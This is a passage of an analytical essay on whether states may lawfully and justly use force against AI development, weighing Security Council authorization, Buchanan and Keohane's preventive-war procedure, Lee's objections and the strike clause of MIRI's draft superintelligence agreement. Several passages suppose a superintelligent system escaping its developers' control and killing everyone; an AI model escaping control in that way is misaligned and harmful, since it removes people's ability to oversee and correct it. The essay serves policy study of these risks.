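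Most of the evidence on public opinion comes from the United States. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter studied presidents' approval ratings in US military disputes from 1945 to 2001. They found that ratings rose by up to nine percentage points more when the Security Council supported the action, and that support from other international bodies had no significant effect. This was not an experiment, so some of the difference may exist because the Council tended to support actions that were popular for other reasons.

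In 2011 Joseph Grieco and colleagues reported an experiment that avoids this problem. They varied who had endorsed an imaginary American mission to East Timor and asked people whether they supported it. Endorsement by international organizations raised support, mainly among people who valued such organizations and did not already trust the president. The researchers compared this to a patient's wish for a second opinion.

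A refusal by the Security Council does not necessarily turn the public against a war. A USA Today/CNN/Gallup poll in March 2003 found that 54 per cent of Americans would favour invading Iraq even if the Council rejected a resolution, but only 47 per cent would if their government did not seek a vote at all. The gap is small and the questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that some people are more willing to support a war if their government has sought authorization, even if the Council refuses it.

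A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone with different interests. Voters could learn a lot from Russian or Chinese support for an American war, because neither government gives it readily. They would learn less if the United States and China both voted to authorize destroying a small country's AI project, since both would benefit from losing a competitor. Votes from elected Security Council members without large AI industries, such as Liberia, would be better evidence that the danger was real.

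Polls and votes measure whether people consider a use of force legitimate. The Council's approval cannot make it morally right to attack a harmless project, and its refusal in 1994 did not make a rescue in Rwanda wrong. Procedure can still matter morally, because a state that submits its evidence to others is less likely to kill people by mistake and shows some respect for those who will bear the risks. Under the Charter, the Council can also let the target state speak, though not vote.

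The approval's moral weight therefore depends on what members did before the vote. Their approval would be a strong reason to think the strike justified if they had examined the evidence, heard the target's engineers and agreed to the same limits on their own projects. If they had instead relied on an American briefing and exempted themselves from the limits, the strike would be just as lawful, but the target's citizens would have little reason to accept the decision.

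## Could a procedure agreed in advance do better?

Members of the Security Council do not have to examine the evidence before they vote for a war, and nobody penalizes a government that misled them. In 2004 the American scholars Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a procedure for preventive wars that would require a review of the evidence and penalize governments that misled the voters. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, drafted an agreement against superintelligence whose members would permit one another to strike.

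### Penalties for a false alarm

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, thought the existing law was both too strict and too lax. One veto can block a justified preventive war, but if the Council approves an unjustified one, nobody has to answer for it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A government that wants to use preventive force signs a contract with a diverse group of states, which commits it to the rest of the procedure.
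2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council, where sceptical governments can question it about the threat and the alternatives to war.
3. After the war, an impartial body investigates whether the attacker's claims were accurate and whether its use of force was proportionate.
4. If the findings are unfavourable, the attacker pays a penalty. If they are favourable, the states that opposed the war may have to help pay for reconstruction or keep the peace.
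5. If the Council blocks the war, the government can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which applies similar checks before and after.

Under Article 51, each state reports on its own acts of self-defence and faces no penalty if the report is false. Buchanan and Keohane would instead have outsiders judge both the facts and whether the attacker's beliefs had been reasonable. A powerful state might refuse to pay a penalty, so they suggested that it deposit the money beforehand, as in the agreements that ended the American hostage crisis with Iran in 1981. They also wanted the Council to agree in advance to treat votes on the inquiry and its penalties as procedural, so that an attacker with a permanent seat could not veto them. Permanent members have long claimed a veto over whether a question is procedural, which complicates this proposal.

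The deposit would make lying more expensive. Suppose a false claim would gain the attacker an advantage worth $100 billion, and the inquiry has an even chance of exposing it. The deposit would have to exceed $200 billion before the attacker could expect to lose money by lying. A deposit that large might deter a government that wanted an oilfield, but a government that expected to end up with the world's only superintelligence would probably forfeit it gladly.

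Penalizing the war's opponents works even less well when the danger is extinction. If the Council refused to act against an AI project and the resulting system killed everyone, nobody would be left to fine the states that had voted no. The scheme would therefore punish states more reliably for needless strikes than for fatal inaction, although it could still penalize those that had opposed a strike if the strike went ahead and an inquiry found it justified.

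### Can a state be liable for what it has not yet done?

The philosopher Steven Lee (2005), in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, objected that no procedure can by itself make a country a legitimate target. Someone who starts shooting at others has made himself liable to defensive force, but a state that is only expected to attack one day has not, and Lee argued that Buchanan and Keohane had failed to explain how it could already be liable. He also pointed out that their reviewing body was not a court. It might become one over time, but that would not give a state legal grounds to intervene now.

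*Preventive Intervention* (Lee, 2007) compared UN authorization of a preventive war to a law that lets the police detain people for crimes they might commit. Even a charge of conspiracy requires some act toward carrying out the plan, because people can change their minds. Similarly, the soldiers who would die in a preventive attack have usually done nothing to the attacker.

Buchanan and Keohane answered in *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005) that the right institutional process could justify preventive force. In a critical survey of the debate, *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018), Banta reports that they expected the process to help keep a war proportionate, even one that overthrew a government. Buchanan later addressed liability more directly, arguing that a government can wrong others by "wrongfully imposing a dire risk" on them long before it attacks.

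That answer is more convincing for uncontrolled AI than for the weapons Buchanan had in mind. A government with a new bomb must still decide to use it, and may never do so. If engineers are training a system that could escape their control, the harm can happen without anyone deciding to attack. The engineers are more like a driver speeding through a crowd than a man who might commit a murder next year. Lee's objection remains strong against a strike on a rival that may later use an obedient superintelligence to dominate others. In either case, the engineers' recklessness does not make the building's cleaners and guards liable to be killed.

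Lee also worried about precedent. He accepted that the proposal's safeguards might prevent some harmful wars, but he thought governments would cite authorized preventive wars to excuse unauthorized ones as long as they had little respect for international authority. He was less critical of limited strikes such as Israel's raid on Osirak, because destroying a reactor violates a lesser right than overthrowing a government and kills fewer people. An attack that destroyed one data centre and went no further would have the same advantages.

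The political scientist Michael Doyle proposed a different test for preventive war. According to Banta, it has four standards: how lethal the threat is, how likely it is, and how legitimate and how legal the response would be. A high score on one can make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for ordinary threats, but a threat of extinction would score so high on lethality that it could make up for almost any weakness in the evidence or the legal case.

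Banta himself objects that rules like these would have done too little to limit the harm that followed the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Inspectors can establish after a war that the attacker lied, but by then the attacked country's institutions may have collapsed.

### Permission to strike

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. They would put every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared, monitored sites. They would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train.

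The agreement's twelfth article, "Protective Actions", covers the use of force. A second version, *Article XII*, appears on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two texts are nearly identical, but the differences are informative.

Both versions allow any member to act alone against another member or a non-member, by sabotaging a project with code, seizing chips, or destroying hardware by military action. The member needs "credible evidence" that the target is carrying out, or "imminently intends" to carry out, prohibited activities aimed at superintelligence, and its action must be necessary and proportionate.

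Another article greatly lowers the burden of proof. Scher and colleagues define any unauthorized development beyond the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and the website's *Article II* has the same presumption. An attacker would have to show only that a training run was too large, not that it was dangerous. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the limit. A developer outside the agreement who repeated that run would count as trying to build something that could destroy humanity.

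A numerical limit is a clear rule, and outsiders can estimate a project's size more easily than its danger. But Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected AI to become dangerous, to leave a margin for better algorithms. A low limit is sensible for deciding when to send inspectors, since a false alarm wastes only their time. If the same limit were part of the case for an airstrike, it would help justify destroying projects that its drafters expected to be harmless.

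Force is meant to be a last resort, so members should first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". They need not wait for the Council's answer or accept a refusal, and each member decides for itself what counts as an emergency. On most accounts of an intelligence recursion, nearly every case would be time-sensitive.

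An attacker must also issue a public statement, at the start or "as soon as security permits". The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify the activities and equipment targeted, and promise to stop once specified conditions are met. This is an improvement on deterrence by sabotage, in which the saboteur can remain anonymous for ever. But the attacker decides when security permits a statement, and it never has to publish its evidence.

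The agreement's Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope that members will usually wait for a ruling, and they set short deadlines to make the wait bearable. A member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Council orders an inspection. But they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Under the agreement, a member may lawfully strike first and defend its decision later.

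In the website version, the Council reports each review to a conference of all the members. The paper drops that step, so the other members might never learn why the Council had cleared a strike. The paper also replaces the website's "shall" with the present tense, so parties "minimize collateral harm" where the website has "shall minimize". Lawyers normally use "shall" for binding duties and often avoid it in political declarations, so negotiators would need to decide which kind of document they were writing.

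In their commentary, Scher and colleagues explain that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unspoken. Their agreement states the threat because they think a clear one deters better, and because a written clause can also set limits. Both reasons are good, but their precedents are weaker, since Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran don't show that states were entitled to act as they did. Another precedent is Operation Desert Fox, in which American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998 after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years. The United States and Britain relied partly on guesses about those years when they argued in 2003 that Iraq had hidden weapons.

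### Would these rules have prevented earlier abuses?

Buchanan and Keohane's scheme is clearly better at guarding against false evidence, because other governments see the evidence before the war and independent investigators check it afterwards. MIRI's agreement would make mistakes about its own members less likely, since inspectors would already be working in their data centres and members could call for surprise inspections, up to 20 a year in any one country. But a country outside the agreement has no duty to admit inspectors, so an attacker would have to rely on its own spies. The agreement could reduce this danger by requiring members to show their evidence to its technical body before striking, even if that body had only a few hours to respond.

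*Hidden motives.* Article XII forbids members to use a strike as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing "broader military objectives". It does not mention crippling a commercial competitor. The rest of the agreement protects better against pretexts than this list does, because every member has already stopped its own work on superintelligence and let others verify it, so no member could lawfully destroy a rival's project and then finish its own. Giving up its own work is the most convincing sign of sincerity an attacker can give, and Buchanan and Keohane's general rules for war require nothing equivalent.

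Old disputes could still motivate an intervention. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China claims it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues hope that Taiwan would follow the rules without formally joining, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If China announced that it had found a hidden cluster near Taipei and sent troops to seize it, few governments would believe it was worried only about superintelligence. Article XII would forbid a permanent occupation of the island but does not expressly rule out a temporary one.

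*Growing aims.* A protective action must end as soon as the coalition certifies that the prohibited activities have stopped, someone verifies that the chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. Verifying that the chips have been destroyed should therefore be enough to end the operation. NATO's mandate in Libya contained nothing so definite. But the second condition may also include "sufficient safeguards to prevent restricted research", which an attacker could use to demand control over universities and laboratories. The attacker also writes its own public conditions for stopping, and the authorization has no expiry date.

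If an inquiry found against an occupier, Buchanan and Keohane would punish the occupier by sharply limiting its power to make decisions in the country. That would discourage a government from starting a war to gain control, but it would not stop a mission from growing during the war. Neither design includes the kind of monitoring during a campaign that Brazil proposed after Libya.

*Unequal enforcement.* MIRI's agreement sets the same training limits for the United States and China as for everyone else, which makes it much fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it gives those two states more power over enforcement, because they are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which acts by consensus. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this arrangement. The draft doesn't require a Council member to abstain from the review of its own strike, so either state could block a finding against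 itself. If India or France carried out an unjustified strike, the Council could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. The United States and China, the two states most able to attack others, would face these penalties only if they agreed to them.

Buchanan and Keohane had avoided that problem by not letting the attacker veto the inquiry, but their coalition of democracies created another. They became sceptical of the coalition in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later article on humanitarian crises and threatened democracies. They noted that democratic leaders answer to their own voters, not to the foreigners they bomb, and that China and Russia would probably see the coalition as a hostile alliance. One of them had attended meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where Chinese participants condemned the idea at length. The coalition could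 hardly persuade China that a strike on a Chinese data centre was more than an attack by its rivals.

Members of MIRI's agreement also promise not to treat "measured" protective actions as provocations, and not to retaliate. Suppose China bombed an American data centre because it wrongly believed that engineers there were hiding a prohibited training run. The United States would have promised not to retaliate against a strike that met the rules, but China could block a finding that this one had broken them. An American president would be under enormous pressure to decide alone whether it had. The promise might hold after a minor act of sabotage, but probably not after an airstrike that killed Americans.

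### What can consent justify?

The promise at least rests on consent. A government may lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, and members of the African Union have agreed in advance to a right of intervention. Lawyers disagree about whether a government can bind itself by treaty to accept an attack that it, or its successor, opposes at the time. Some think the government must still consent when force is used, while others would accept a treaty that defined the conditions precisely.

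Cyprus shows what can go wrong when states agree in advance to allow intervention. When the island became independent in 1960, it signed a treaty under which Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its constitution. If joint action proved impossible, each could act alone "with the sole aim" of restoring the arrangements of 1960. In July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded five days later, citing the treaty. The coup collapsed within days, but in August the Turkish army attacked again and took more than a third of the island, where Turkish troops remain. The treaty had stated a limited purpose, as Article XII does, but once Turkey had an army on the island, it decided for itself what that purpose required.

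Buchanan and Keohane tried to design a safer kind of advance consent. A democracy could choose which states might come to its aid after a coup or during mass violence, and its legitimate government could cancel the arrangement at any time. Buchanan and Keohane thought most governments would regard consent that could not be withdrawn as incompatible with sovereignty. The Security Council could also void the arrangement with nine votes and no veto. They limited the scheme to democratically elected governments so that autocrats could not use it to stay in power against popular opposition.

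MIRI's agreement is far stricter. A member must give a year's notice before leaving and, during that year, remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Even after it leaves, the other members may attack if they find credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. The strictness makes sense because a state could otherwise resign the day before starting a prohibited training run. Requiring a state to give up its clusters as it leaves also seems fair if it accepted that condition when it joined. But a permanent right to bomb a former member can no longer rest on that country's consent, because the country has withdrawn it.

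Scher and colleagues mention gentler ways to hold members to their promises. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that let either side shut the chips down permanently. Chip-makers could build in locks that need regular approval from several governments, or members could keep important equipment in third countries. These measures also carry risks, since hackers might find the switches and a government might use them for advantage. But if a country had agreed to have its chips switched off, its computers could be disabled without killing its engineers or launching an air strike.

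Countries that never joined the treaty have not consented to its terms. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies the old rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. The United States has never ratified the convention but treats much of it as customary law. The website's *Article I* obliges members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in countries outside the treaty. Members can promise this to one another, but the promise gives them no rights over those countries.

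A ban on superintelligence might eventually become customary law and bind nearly everyone, but that would not automatically give anyone the right to enforce it militarily. The UN Charter takes priority over other treaties, and Buchanan and Keohane observe that this applies even to the Genocide Convention. Since that convention cannot authorize an attack even on a country that has signed it, it is hard to see how a treaty against superintelligence could authorize an attack on a country that never joined. The country attacked would have a right to defend itself and to ask its allies for help, whatever the treaty's members had promised each other.

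Article XII relies on the right of self-defence to avoid this problem, stating that the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". But states already have that right under the Charter, and a new treaty would not change its limits. Abecassis, a co-author of the draft, describes the coalition as a defensive military alliance, like those that former enemies have formed against a common threat. Members of an alliance can promise to defend each other from attack, but they cannot decide by vote that an outsider's training run counts as one.

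The clause might endanger the rest of the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a *jus cogens* rule when states conclude it, and they cannot save it by removing the conflicting part. If a court held that Article XII permitted aggression, the ban on dangerous training could be void too. A treaty is also void if a state was forced to sign by an unlawful threat of force. A small country that joined only because members had threatened to bomb its data centres could later argue that it had never been bound. Economic pressure does not void a treaty, so members would be legally safer recruiting reluctant states with trade restrictions and offers of AI services.

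The drafters could avoid most of these difficulties by requiring Security Council authorization for any strike on a non-member. They cite the Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea, which had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a precedent for acting against a former member. But the Council authorized those sanctions, and they did not include force. An agreement led by the United States and China would already have the support of two of the five states with a veto. If its members could not then persuade Russia, Britain and France that a small country's project threatened everyone, they should doubt their evidence.

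### Would anyone need to be forced?

Governments that feared superintelligence enough to sign such an agreement might keep to it without being threatened. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. If superintelligence would give one country decisive military power, its rivals may go to war to stop it, and the racing country may lose control of what it builds. A government that expects superintelligence to bring such power should therefore also see that the race is likely to end badly. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each side would rather stop if it could be confident that the other had stopped too, so these governments need inspections and reassurance more than threats.

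Suppose each government ranks the outcomes from best to worst: both stop, it races alone, both race, the other races alone. Neither gains by racing if it expects the other to stop, but each will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. The argument depends on both governments preferring a joint stop to racing alone. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence might prefer to race alone, and inspections showing that its rival had stopped would then give it no reason to stop too.

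Scher and colleagues accept much of this about the United States and China, but reply that everyone able to build the technology has to share the fear. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. They aim their strike clause partly at leaders who wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them.

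Better algorithms could increase the number of holdouts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, work that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which their agreement requires any monitoring. A December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that developers who are catching up may cut the computation they need by a factor of as much as 60 in a year, in which case the same drop would take little more than a year. The agreement therefore restricts research as well as chips, and it would become harder to enforce the longer governments waited to sign.

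The holdout problem is real, but it justifies less force than Article XII allows. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join a coalition led by the United States and China, which could withhold chips from any state that refused. Force would be useful only against a holdout that already had enough chips and was too weak to retaliate. It would not work if algorithms improved so much that a few researchers could develop dangerous AI on ordinary computers, because there would be too many possible sites to attack.

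American and Chinese diplomats have taken only the first steps towards an agreement. In September 2026 the two governments held a dialogue on AI and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November they reached further understandings in Shenzhen. A direct channel could keep governments from mistaking a malfunction or a false report for an attack, which makes it valuable even to those that intend to keep racing. It also resembles the confidence-building measures that come first in Scher and colleagues' staged plan.

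By early December, however, the two countries had no treaty halting work on superintelligence. Under MIRI's draft, each country's inspectors would have to be present in the other's data centres and approve large training runs in writing before they began. Governments that will not yet accept these terms from each other are in a poor position to demand them of a third country, and in a worse one to bomb it for refusing.
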